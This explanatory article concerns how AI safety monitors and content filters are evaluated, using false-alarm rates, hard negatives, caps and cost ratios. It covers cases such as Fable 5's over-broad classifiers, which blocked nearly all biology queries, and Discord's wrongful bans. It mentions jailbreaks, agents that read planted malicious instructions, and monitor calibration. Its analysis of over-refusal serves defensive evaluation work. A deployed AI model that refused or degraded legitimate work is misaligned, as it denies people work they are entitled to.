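XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, so a model can't pass by answering everything. A year later, Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a larger test with 80,000 prompts that look harmful but are meant to be harmless, which they used language models to write and check. Among the models they tested, those that looked safer because they refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation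 close to 0.9.

Those models are now several generations old, so the rankings have little current value, but the method is still used. AutoMonitor-Bench applies it to monitors, using its paired benign answers. It also finds that fewer misses go with more false alarms, though its correlation of −0.54 is considerably weaker than OR-Bench's. The two figures come from different tasks and different kinds of correlation, so the gap doesn't prove that the trade-off has eased. Both figures compare different models, not different thresholds on one monitor.

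Some of the newest evidence concerns filters that sit in front of a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark, while Anthropic put it at under 5% of sessions in ordinary use.

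### What hard negatives reveal

The safe prompts in XSTest are hard negatives, meaning harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. They test whether a monitor responds to a request's purpose or only to its vocabulary. Random traffic contains too few such cases to test this well. A monitor that blocked every mention of poison might be useless to toxicologists and still have a very low false-alarm rate on general traffic.

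The rate on hard negatives doesn't predict the rate on ordinary traffic, because it leaves out how common such cases are. Write *h* for the share of harmless traffic that consists of hard negatives, and use separate false-alarm rates for the hard cases and the easy ones:

$$f = h f_{\text{hard}} + (1-h) f_{\text{easy}}$$

Suppose 2,000 of the million daily exchanges in the running example are hard negatives. Monitor A flags 30% of them, or 600, and 0.04% of the easy exchanges, or about 400, for a total of about 1,000 false alarms, as before. Monitor C flags only 10% of the hard negatives but 0.2% of the easy exchanges.

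| | Monitor A | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on hard negatives | 30% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate on easy cases | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| False alarms a day, hard cases | 600 | 200 |
| False alarms a day, easy cases | about 400 | about 2,000 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 0.1% | about 0.22% |

C looks three times better than A on a test set of hard negatives, but it raises more than twice as many false alarms on the company's traffic. An evaluator needs both rates and an estimate of *h*, which can be hard to obtain because somebody has to read a sample of live traffic.

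The two kinds of test can give very different results. One monitor flagged 95% of the refusal twins described earlier, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless tasks. Both numbers are valid, but the first is relevant to users whose work looks suspicious, while the second is closer to what most users would experience.

### What the alert sets off

None of these scores measures what happens to a person who is wrongly flagged. That depends on the action the alert triggers, and the same classifier can trigger very different actions.

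Some alerts only add a record to a file. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude, after each response, briefly assesses whether the conversation may involve harm and assigns a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Monitor B has the same false-alarm rate, which would be hard to defend in a filter that blocked people. But this system is passive, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes, and leaves blocking to other safeguards. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so the figure could be higher or lower against cases that people had checked.

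An alert can also trigger a second automated check. On Claude Opus 5, a small classifier reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends suspicious requests for a further check, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If the second stage clears the request, the first stage's false alarm uses some extra computing and perhaps adds a short delay.

| Action | What a user with a harmless request loses |
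|---|---|
| Log entry | Nothing, unless someone reads it |
| Second automated check | A little time at most |
| Human review | Some privacy, and time if the request has to wait |
| Weaker model | Part of the quality of the answer |
| Refusal | The answer |
| Ban | The account and everything that depends on it |

If monitor A only logs what it flags, its thousand daily false alarms add a thousand lines to a file, but if it locks users out, a thousand people wrongly lose access every day. The false-alarm rate is 0.1% in both cases, so an evaluation should report the action alongside the rate. Two cases from 2026 show what can go wrong when the action falls between logging and a lockout.

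### Claude Fable 5: a weaker answer instead of a refusal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would flag some harmless requests.

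The 5% is the share of sessions flagged, so it is only an approximate upper limit on false alarms. It is also an average over all users, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later reported that the model had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. If biology made up 2% of sessions and nine in ten of those fell back to another model, they would add only 1.8 percentage points to the average, even though biologists would lose the new model in almost every biology session.

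Complaints began within hours. According to the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that ordinary cancer terminology was enough to set off the safeguards. One report can't establish how often this happened, but it is consistent with a filter that covered nearly the whole field.

A different safeguard caused more anger, although Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. It worsened answers to requests about developing advanced AI models without notifying the user. The company then made the safeguard visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. A hidden false alarm is worse for users than a visible one, because users who don't know about it can't rephrase the question, switch to another model or complain.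 The company also misses complaints that would help it find its mistakes, and researchers testing the model may publish wrong results.

Anthropic's defence of the visible fallbacks is fairly strong. The company argues that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A user sent to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer from a capable model, and is no worse off than before Fable 5 existed. These points support a broad filter as a temporary measure, but they do little for people in the affected fields, who get almost none of the new model's benefit. According to Anthropic's technical report on the release, the fallbacks make Fable 5 perform only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

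Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. In August it reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier still catches nearly all the harmful and dual-use requests, as Anthropic intends, then about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on requests the company is now willing to answer. With Fable 5.1, it announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but elsewhere in the same announcement it described the 60% as a fall in interventions per session, which would include correct ones. Part of the drop comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. An alert on such a request used to be correct under the company's rules and would now be a false alarm. A fall in alerts can therefore reflect a better classifier, a more permissive rule or both, and a single percentage doesn't separate them.

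### Discord: a ban instead of a pause

Discord, a chat platform, compares the images users upload with known harmful material. In July 2026 it admitted that it had wrongly banned about 8,200 people since May. According to GMX, its chief technology officer, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, said that about 200 were banned over grid-like images and about 8,000 over other harmless pictures. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user claimed to have been permanently suspended for alleged child sexual abuse material after posting a screenshot from the game Minecraft.

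PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes a common form of image matching called perceptual hashing. The software turns an image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on how bright it is compared with its neighbours. Images with similar patterns of values count as matches. Discord hasn't confirmed that it uses this exact method, but it would help explain why grids were flagged, since a chessboard is a pattern of light and dark squares. People who write hard negatives usually choose cases that look suspicious to people. No person would mistake a chessboard for abuse, so a test set of that kind would probably have missed this error.

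Discord's policy allowed for false alarms by pausing a user's uploads after a match until a member of staff had reviewed the image. A bug turned the pause into a ban and kept the ban in place after staff cleared the account, so reviewers could reach the right verdict without restoring the user's access. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* gives the same two faults. Discord says it has since restored all the accounts.

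The number of errors an evaluator counts depends on which stage of the system they check. An evaluator testing the image matcher alone would count each harmless match as a false alarm. If they tested the matcher and the reviewers together, they would count no error whenever the reviewers cleared the image. They would have found the 8,200 wrongful bans only by checking what happened to the accounts.

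### Does a false alarm that is only reviewed do any harm?

Discord's plan relied on the argument that false alarms are harmless if a person checks every alert before anyone acts on it, so the monitor can raise many of them. Many operators find this argument persuasive. It has five premises.

1. The alert changes nothing for the user while the review is pending.
2. The reviewer recognises a harmless case as harmless.
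3. The system carries out the reviewer's verdict.
4. Having a stranger read the case does not harm the user.
5. The reviewer's time costs nothing that matters.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows. Each of them can fail.

The usual objection to the first premise is delay. Even if Discord's system had worked as intended, a user with a harmless picture would have been unable to upload anything until someone looked at it. An operator can avoid this by letting users carry on during the review, as Anthropic does with self-assessment, but this also delays the response to harmful users. Claude has already answered by the time the assessment happens, so even a correct alert comes too late to prevent that answer. That may be fine for catching a fraud campaign that runs for weeks, but it is a poor way to stop a single dangerous answer, which is why Anthropic keeps separate safeguards that block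 in real time.

Even a small error rate among reviewers would make the second premise false. If reviewers wrongly upheld 2% of monitor A's 1,000 daily false alarms, they would punish 20 innocent users a day. Even if they also upheld all 90 correct alerts, about 18% of the people punished would be innocent. Reviewers may also make more errors if a long run of false alarms makes them inattentive. An operator could offer appeals or require a second reviewer before any serious penalty. Either would reduce the number of innocent people punished but would take more staff time.

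Discord's case is the counterexample to the third premise. Its bug affected people for about two months before the company publicly explained it, so the case is relevant to review in general, even though a bug is easier to fix than a reviewer's judgment. A simple safeguard would be to compare the list of cleared accounts with the list of banned ones every day.

Privacy is harder to settle. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would keep all traffic on that model and similar ones for 30 days, delete it afterwards in almost all cases, and log all human access to it. It argued that the data would help it detect complex attacks and reduce false positives. Flagged conversations may be kept for investigation. Some independent evaluators withheld their confidential test prompts rather than accept the retention policy, so the possibility of review can change what people are willing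 to submit. Anthropic has since announced a system for business customers that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, where the customer carries out any human review by default. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. These changes address companies' worries about trade secrets, but they may not reassure employees, who could prefer review by a stranger at Anthropic to review by their own manager. Whether a confidential reading with no further consequences is a harm is partly a moral question, but not everyone whose messages are involved accepted that it is harmless.

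The fifth premise is the least plausible at scale. At ten minutes each, monitor A's false alarms would take about 167 hours a day to review, which is a full day's work for 21 people. Monitor B's would take ten times as long. A priority score reduces this work because reviewers can start with the most serious alerts and leave the rest unopened. An unopened false alarm takes almost no reviewer time, but an unopened alert about a harmful case is a miss in practice, even though it counts as caught in the monitor's detection rate.

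## False alarms as a cap: detection within a fixed budget

Suppose the company in the running example employs 23 people to read alerts, and each alert takes ten minutes. They can read about 1,100 alerts a day, which covers monitor A's 1,090 but only about a tenth of monitor B's 10,100. The company therefore can't run B at its current threshold, and it can tell this without working out how bad a false alarm is. It can set a limit on false alarms, known as a false-alarm budget, and look for the monitor that catches the most harm within it.

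### The constrained objective

Write *d*(*t*) and *f*(*t*) for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at threshold *t*, and α for the cap. The task is then

$$\max_t \; d(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(t) \le \alpha$$

For a single monitor, the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps false alarms within the cap, since lowering the threshold never reduces detection. On a ROC plot, the evaluator draws a vertical line at the cap, α, and reads each monitor's detection rate where its curve meets the line. With a cap of 0.1%, monitor A detects 90%, while B's current threshold produces too many false alarms. If the cap is 1%, both monitors qualify and B has the higher detection rate, at 99%.

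Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how much a comparison between monitors can depend on the cap. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, Gao compared a monitor that used only the words of a request with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. With a 5% cap, the probe caught 50% of the high-stakes requests and the word-based monitor caught 38%. With a 10% cap, the probe no longer led. It caught 65% and the word-based monitor caught 67%, a difference that could easily be chance.

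The same comparison shows a weakness of the constrained objective: it does not reward a monitor for staying well below the cap. At the 10% setting, the word-based monitor scored higher than the probe even though it flagged 5% of the harmless test requests and the probe flagged 2%.

A monitor can also rank cases well overall and still catch nothing within a strict cap. Gao tested another probe on AI agents that had read planted malicious instructions. It scored an unsafe run higher than a safe one about 92% of the time, but at the threshold set for a 5% cap it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. The 92% counts every pair of safe and unsafe runs, whereas the threshold for a strict cap depends only on the highest-scoring safe cases. If a few of those have very high scores, the threshold has to be above them, and most of the unsafe cases may fall below it.

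### Setting a threshold and freezing it

Evaluators usually set the threshold on harmless cases alone:

1. They choose the unit and the cap, such as 0.1% of exchanges.
2. They collect harmless cases that resemble the expected traffic and that played no part in training the monitor. These form the calibration set.
3. They run the monitor and record the score of each case. If the unit is a session or a task, they record its highest score, because one message above the threshold is enough to flag the whole session.
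4. They sort the scores and place the threshold so that no more than the permitted number lie above it. With 10,000 harmless exchanges and a cap of 0.1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score. The monitor alerts only on scores strictly above it, so at most ten calibration cases raise an alert.
5. They freeze the threshold and run the monitor on separate test cases. The harmless ones show what the false-alarm rate turned out to be, and the harmful ones give the detection rate.

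An evaluator who adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results can always make the false-alarm rate on the test meet the cap, regardless of the rate on new traffic. Gao's procedure prevents this by storing a digital fingerprint of each threshold before the test. It also allows only one use of the test data and keeps failed runs in the record.

### A limit on false alarms or a limit on reviews

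Having only 23 reviewers limits the total number of alerts, including correct ones. As long as harm is rare, nearly all alerts are false, so this limit gives nearly the same threshold as a cap on false alarms. It is also easier to enforce, because the company can open the 1,100 highest-scoring exchanges each day without labelling any.

A cap on the false-alarm rate and a limit on how many alerts reviewers can open have different effects when the amount of harm or traffic changes. If a fraud campaign increases the number of harmful exchanges from 100 to 50,000 a day, monitor A at its usual threshold produces 45,000 correct alerts and about 950 false ones. The cap permits all of them, but the reviewers would leave more than 97% unopened. If the total number of exchanges doubles, a 0.1% cap allows twice as many false alarms, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

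### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published false-alarm figures for several generations of one filter, the Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content that Anthropic uses to generate training examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype, built to be as hard as possible to get past, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Improved methods reduced this to about 1.74%.

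They then built a version for chemical weapons only and set its thresholds by the constrained objective. One classifier read the user's input and another read the model's output, each with its own threshold. The team tried different pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) while meeting three caps:

- Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
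- The false-alarm rate on single WildChat queries could be at most 5%.
- Refusals could rise by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, the test of harmless prompts that look harmful.

The OR-Bench cap covers hard negatives, which a cap on ordinary traffic would barely register.

On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the rise was not statistically significant. If a symmetrical 95% interval around 0.38 includes zero, it must also include 0.76 percentage points, so the sample is compatible with both no extra refusals and 7,600 extra refusals per million conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

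*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A probe that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Because the probe doesn't refuse anything itself, its threshold can be far lower than a filter's. If the probe escalates a share *f*₁ of harmless exchanges, and the second stage refuses a share *f*₂ of those, the final false-alarm rate is *f*₁ × *f*₂. The detection rate is also a product, because the second stage never receives the harmful exchanges that the probe misses. In an earlier two-stage version, the team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

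The team tested the final system in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor runs on live traffic without affecting users. The test covered traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The table of live refusal rates in the paper itself suggests a much smaller improvement:

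| System | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading input and output together | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version without a probe | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

The final system refuses about a third less than the rebuilt earlier design, but more than the two-stage version before it. Even this comparison is rough, because the systems did not all guard the same Claude model.

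The 0.38% is the rise in refusals over an unguarded model caused by a filter for chemical weapons, estimated from a small sample of conversations. The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged by a filter that covers more kinds of weapon. Counting conversations instead of queries could account for much of the gap. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a conversation of eight queries would have a 0.4% chance of at least one flag. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so it is better read as an approximate upper limit on false alarms.

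The final system may still be the best of the four. It cost about an eighth as much to run as the two-stage version and did better in the team's security tests. If 0.1% is an acceptable false-alarm rate, the company has little reason to give up those advantages to lower its rate from 0.050% to 0.036%.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the rates on live traffic were lower. Rates can also be higher on new traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Keeping to 1% there required stricter thresholds, which raised the number of test requests one monitor let through from 162 to 270, out of 344. A cap is therefore reliable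 only for traffic that resembles the calibration set.

### How many harmless cases a small rate requires

A test with no false alarms does not show that the false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

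The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 harmless cases, that shows with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below about 1%. On the company's traffic, that could mean up to 10,000 false alarms a day.

Gao gives the exact minimum number of harmless cases for a cap α, where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong:

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

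With δ at 5%, a 10% cap needs 29 cases, a 5% cap needs 59 and a 0.1% cap needs 2,995. These numbers apply only if none of the cases raises an alert. Each false alarm in the test increases the number required:

| False alarms seen | 95% upper limit on the rate | Harmless cases needed to show a rate of 0.1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | about 10,500 |
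| 10 | 17.0/*n* | about 17,000 |

A good monitor will often fail a test of 3,000 cases. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the cap, has only a 55% chance of completing the test without a false alarm. An evaluator who wants to pass such monitors reliably needs a much larger test.

The cases must also be independent. Three thousand messages from 100 conversations provide much less evidence than 3,000 messages from separate conversations, because false alarms tend to cluster within a conversation. One of Gao's tests covered agents that operate business software through a browser. The test data contained 2,237 steps, but the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless task types. That was too few to support even a 10% cap, so Gao set no threshold.

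### Guarding against a lucky calibration set

A calibration set can be easier than live traffic by chance. Its scores are then unusually low, so the threshold is set too low and the monitor raises more false alarms in use than the cap allows. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study two corrections for this in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using monitors that check a language model's output as the model generates it.

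The milder correction is called *conformal risk control*. It adds one imaginary harmless case to the calibration set and counts it as a false alarm. If *k* of the *n* real cases raise an alert, the threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% cap, the evaluator sets the threshold to allow nine false alarms instead of ten. This guarantees that the true false-alarm rate, averaged over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, stays within the cap. The threshold from any particular set can still produce a rate above the cap.

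The stricter correction limits how often that happens. The evaluator calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and accepts a threshold only if the bound is within the cap. At 95% confidence, no more than one calibration set in 20 should produce a threshold that is too low. The table compares the two corrections with simply matching the cap, for 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% cap. It uses the exact bound from Gao's paper (Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly different one) and assumes no two cases have the same score.

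| Rule | False alarms permitted in calibration | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the cap | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

Conformal risk control removes the small average excess but leaves the evaluator with almost an even chance of breaking the cap. The 95% rule protects against bad luck, but it leaves half the budget unused on average, and its higher threshold causes more misses. When Schirmer and colleagues tried both methods on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, false alarms stayed within the guaranteed limits. On the mathematical solutions, conformal risk control caught more of the errors, as expected. However, one set of their tests used caps between 5% and 50%, far looser than the 0.1% that a filter on a popular chatbot might need.

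Neither correction helps if live traffic differs in kind from the calibration set. In Gao's test on agents that had read planted instructions, each case covered ten attempts at a task, and an alert on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Gao used 100 calibration cases to set thresholds that should keep the false-alarm rate within a 10% cap, at 95% confidence. On the test cases, the three main monitors had false-alarm rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. The lowest rate, 18.7%, was 14 cases out of 75. Gao calculates that a result that bad would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

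A monitor can also meet an overall cap while having a much higher false alarm rate in one group. At the 5% setting in the same test, one monitor flagged 2.7% of the harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those that involved the workplace chat program Slack. An operator could require every group to meet the cap separately. Each group would then need its own calibration set, so ten groups, each with a 0.1% cap, would require about 30,000 harmless cases in total.

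### Monitors that never raise an alert

A monitor can meet a false-alarm cap by never raising an alarm. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, ran into this problem with monitors that warn when an AI agent's task is heading for failure. They used successful runs to set alarm thresholds for a 10% cap on false alarms. Their main monitor came fairly close, with average false-alarm rates between about 7% and 13% across benchmarks and settings.

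For comparison, they also trained simpler monitors that sort an agent's history into at most 8, 16, 32 or 64 states, each with a single risk score. Of 48 such monitors, 25 raised no alert on any test run because their scores were too coarse. So many successful calibration runs had reached the riskiest state that alerting on it would have exceeded the false-alarm cap, and there was no higher score at which to alert instead.

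The same thing could happen to the company. Suppose a monitor labels exchanges only as low, medium or high risk, and gives the "high" label to 90% of harmful exchanges and 0.3% of harmless ones. Alerting on every "high" exchange would break a 0.1% cap, so if the company must treat them all alike, its detection rate is zero. It could instead alert on a random third of them, which would meet the cap and catch 30% of harmful exchanges. A second check that sorts the "high" exchanges better than chance would catch more.

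Tied scores can cause subtler mistakes. Huang and colleagues meant to place each threshold just above a score that several calibration runs shared, but their software originally compared the numbers at too low a precision. This erased the gap, so the tied runs triggered alerts. The error inflated the false-alarm and detection rates for several monitors until the team corrected it.

Gao avoids giving silent monitors credit for a false-alarm rate of 0% by recording a monitor with no valid threshold as an abstention.

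### The case for a cap, and the price it hides

The main argument for a cap is that it needs little information. Nobody can estimate with much confidence how much damage one missed request for help with a weapon would do, and estimates could differ by a factor of thousands. The company also doesn't know how many of its million daily exchanges are harmful. It can still measure the false-alarm rate on harmless exchanges and keep it below 0.1%. Gao also writes out an objective that weighs gains against losses, but uses the capped one because the experiments did not measure the loss from a needless review or a wrongly blocked action.

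A cap on false alarms is also useful when the number of staff is fixed. If 23 people are on duty tonight and a calculation shows that 40 would be worthwhile, the company can't act on it until it hires more. A cap can also serve as a public commitment. A school that checks essays for AI writing may want to tell students in advance how rarely the software will wrongly flag honest work.

Critics can reply that the cap only hides the trade-off between misses and false alarms. If the company rejects monitor B because of a 0.1% cap, it gives up nine catches a day to avoid about 9,000 false alarms. It is acting as if one miss is less bad than 1,000 false alarms, although nobody may have considered or agreed to that ratio. Keeping the same cap would also mean placing less value on each catch as harm became more common. If harmful exchanges became ten times as common, the company would give up 90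 catches a day to avoid about 9,000 false alarms, which treats a miss as less bad than 100 false alarms.

This objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on where the cap came from. On any given night the number of reviewers is fixed, so the implied ratio reflects the company's capacity rather than its values. Over a year, the company chooses how many reviewers to hire, so the ratio is its own decision. Capacity is a weaker justification for caps on refusals or bans, since software can refuse any number of requests. Round figures such as 0.1%, 5% and the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allow suggest that evaluators often choose caps by convention.

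An evaluator can report detection at several caps instead of one to show how many more false alarms come with each extra catch. Suppose monitor A would catch 90 harmful exchanges at a cap of 0.1% and 91 at 0.2%. The looser cap would add about 1,000 false alarms for one extra catch, and many companies would keep the stricter cap. If monitor A would catch 98 at 0.2%, the looser cap would add only about 125 false alarms per extra catch, and the company would have good reason to reconsider the 0.1% cap.

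## False alarms as a price: expected cost and weighted scores

A company doesn't need a cap if it can say how many false alarms it judges to be as bad as one miss. This number is called the *cost ratio*. The company can use it to weight each monitor's errors, add them up, and choose the monitor with the lower total.

### Expected cost

Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and write *p*, *d* and *f* for prevalence, detection rate and false-alarm rate as before. A share *p* of cases is harmful and the monitor misses a fraction 1 − *d* of them. A share 1 − *p* is harmless and the monitor flags a fraction *f* of those. The average cost is therefore

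$$\text{expected cost per case} = p(1-d)M + (1-p)fF$$

Only the cost ratio, *r* = *M*/*F*, affects the choice of monitor, because doubling both prices doubles every monitor's cost and leaves the ranking unchanged. If a false alarm costs one unit, monitor A's 10 misses and roughly 1,000 false alarms cost 10*r* + 1,000 a day, while monitor B's single miss and roughly 10,000 false alarms cost *r* + 10,000. The totals are equal when *r* is about 1,000, so B is better only if a miss is worse than about 1,000 false alarms.

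The break-even for any two monitors follows from setting their expected costs equal:

$$r^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{f_B - f_A}{d_B - d_A}$$

For A and B, the first fraction is 9,999 and the second is 0.009/0.09, or 0.1. The break-even is therefore about 1,000, almost entirely because harm is so rare. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the break-even would drop to about 100, and the company might reasonably switch to B even if it judged each error to be as bad as before.

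### The best threshold for a probability

Some monitors estimate the probability *q* that a case is harmful. The operator can then work out the best threshold from the prices alone. Raising an alert costs *F* if the case is harmless, which has probability 1 − *q*. Staying silent costs *M* if the case is harmful, which has probability *q*. An alert is the cheaper option when (1 − *q*)*F* is no more than *qM*, which rearranges to

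$$q \ge \frac{F}{F+M} = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

With a cost ratio of 1,000, the monitor should raise an alert whenever the probability of harm is at least about 0.1%. Nearly all cases close to that threshold will be harmless, but flagging them is still the right decision at this cost ratio. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

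Elkan also allows correct decisions to have costs and benefits. In his card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it 20 dollars because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On a payment of 1,000 dollars, a false alarm leaves the bank 40 dollars worse off than approving, and a miss leaves it 1,020 dollars worse off than refusing. The bank should therefore refuse when the probability of fraud is above 40/1,060, or about 4%. On a payment of 100 dollars, the threshold is about 15%. Using a single cost ratio for every case is a simplification, and a chatbot filter that looks for both weapons and petty fraud would need at least two.

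All prices must be measured from the same baseline. A well-known dataset of German loan applicants comes with a cost table that assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 to a correct decision. Elkan objects that the bank's cash position is the same after any rejection, whatever the applicant would have done. The table gives the wrong total profit because it omits the bank's gains from repaid loans, but it gives the right threshold because the difference between the two possible decisions about each customer is correct. Counting the same harm twice is a worse mistake because it changes the threshold. If a company charges 1,000 for a miss and also credits 1,000 for a catch, it has in effect priced a miss at 2,000, and it will alert at a probability of 0.05% instead of 0.1%.

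The threshold rule also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that one in 100 of the cases scored at 1% is harmful. A monitor can rank cases well without being calibrated. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten. The ranking stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk hears that it is 4% and may turn down a biopsy he needs.

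Monitors often lose calibration because their training data contained far more harm than live traffic does. Elkan proves a correction for this, which is simplest in odds:

$$\text{live odds} = \text{odds from the score} \times \frac{\text{odds of harm in live traffic}}{\text{odds of harm in training}}$$

Suppose half of a monitor's training cases were harmful, and the monitor gives an exchange a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. That is just below the 0.1% threshold for a cost ratio of 1,000, so the monitor should not flag the exchange. An operator who applied that threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag far too many exchanges.

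The correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and that harmful and harmless cases each look the same in live traffic as they did in training. For classifiers that rank cases well but output exaggerated probabilities, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment. The operator tries many thresholds on labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost.

### The detection cost function

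NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has long used expected cost to score speaker recognition. In the task that NIST (2024) describes, a system receives a sample of a target person and must decide whether that person appears in another recording. Both NIST (2000) and NIST (2016) define the *detection cost function* as

$$C_{\text{Det}} = C_{\text{Miss}} P_{\text{Target}} P_{\text{Miss}} + C_{\text{FA}} (1-P_{\text{Target}}) P_{\text{FA}}$$

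This is the expected cost from above in different notation. *P*<sub>Miss</sub> and *P*<sub>FA</sub> are the miss and false-alarm rates that the test measures. The organisers choose the two costs and the prevalence of the target in advance.

The organisers choose the assumed prevalence, so it doesn't have to match the share of targets in the test. They can include enough target recordings to measure the miss rate well and still score the systems as if targets were rare. A benchmark such as AutoMonitor-Bench, in which half the cases are harmful, could do the same by publishing an assumed prevalence with its two error rates.

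The two error costs and the prevalence chosen by the organisers affect the ranking only through one number, which is the cost of a miss times the odds of a target, divided by the cost of a false alarm. Making a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm at a prevalence of 1% gives the same ranking as equal costs at a prevalence of about 9%. The ranking alone therefore doesn't show whether the organisers thought misses were serious or targets were common.

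Organisers can also change the parameters from one year to the next. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST did so for the latest round of a series that began in 1996. A lower cost than in an earlier round may therefore reflect the new parameters, so a fair comparison has to use the miss and false-alarm rates.

TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, written for a 2026 speaker-verification challenge, uses the minimum detection cost as its secondary measure. This is the lowest detection cost at any threshold, and the organisers can find it only after the test because it requires the right answers. It measures how well a system's scores separate targets from everyone else, but not whether the developers could have picked that threshold beforehand. Any threshold fixed before the test would give the same detection cost or a higher one.

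### Net benefit

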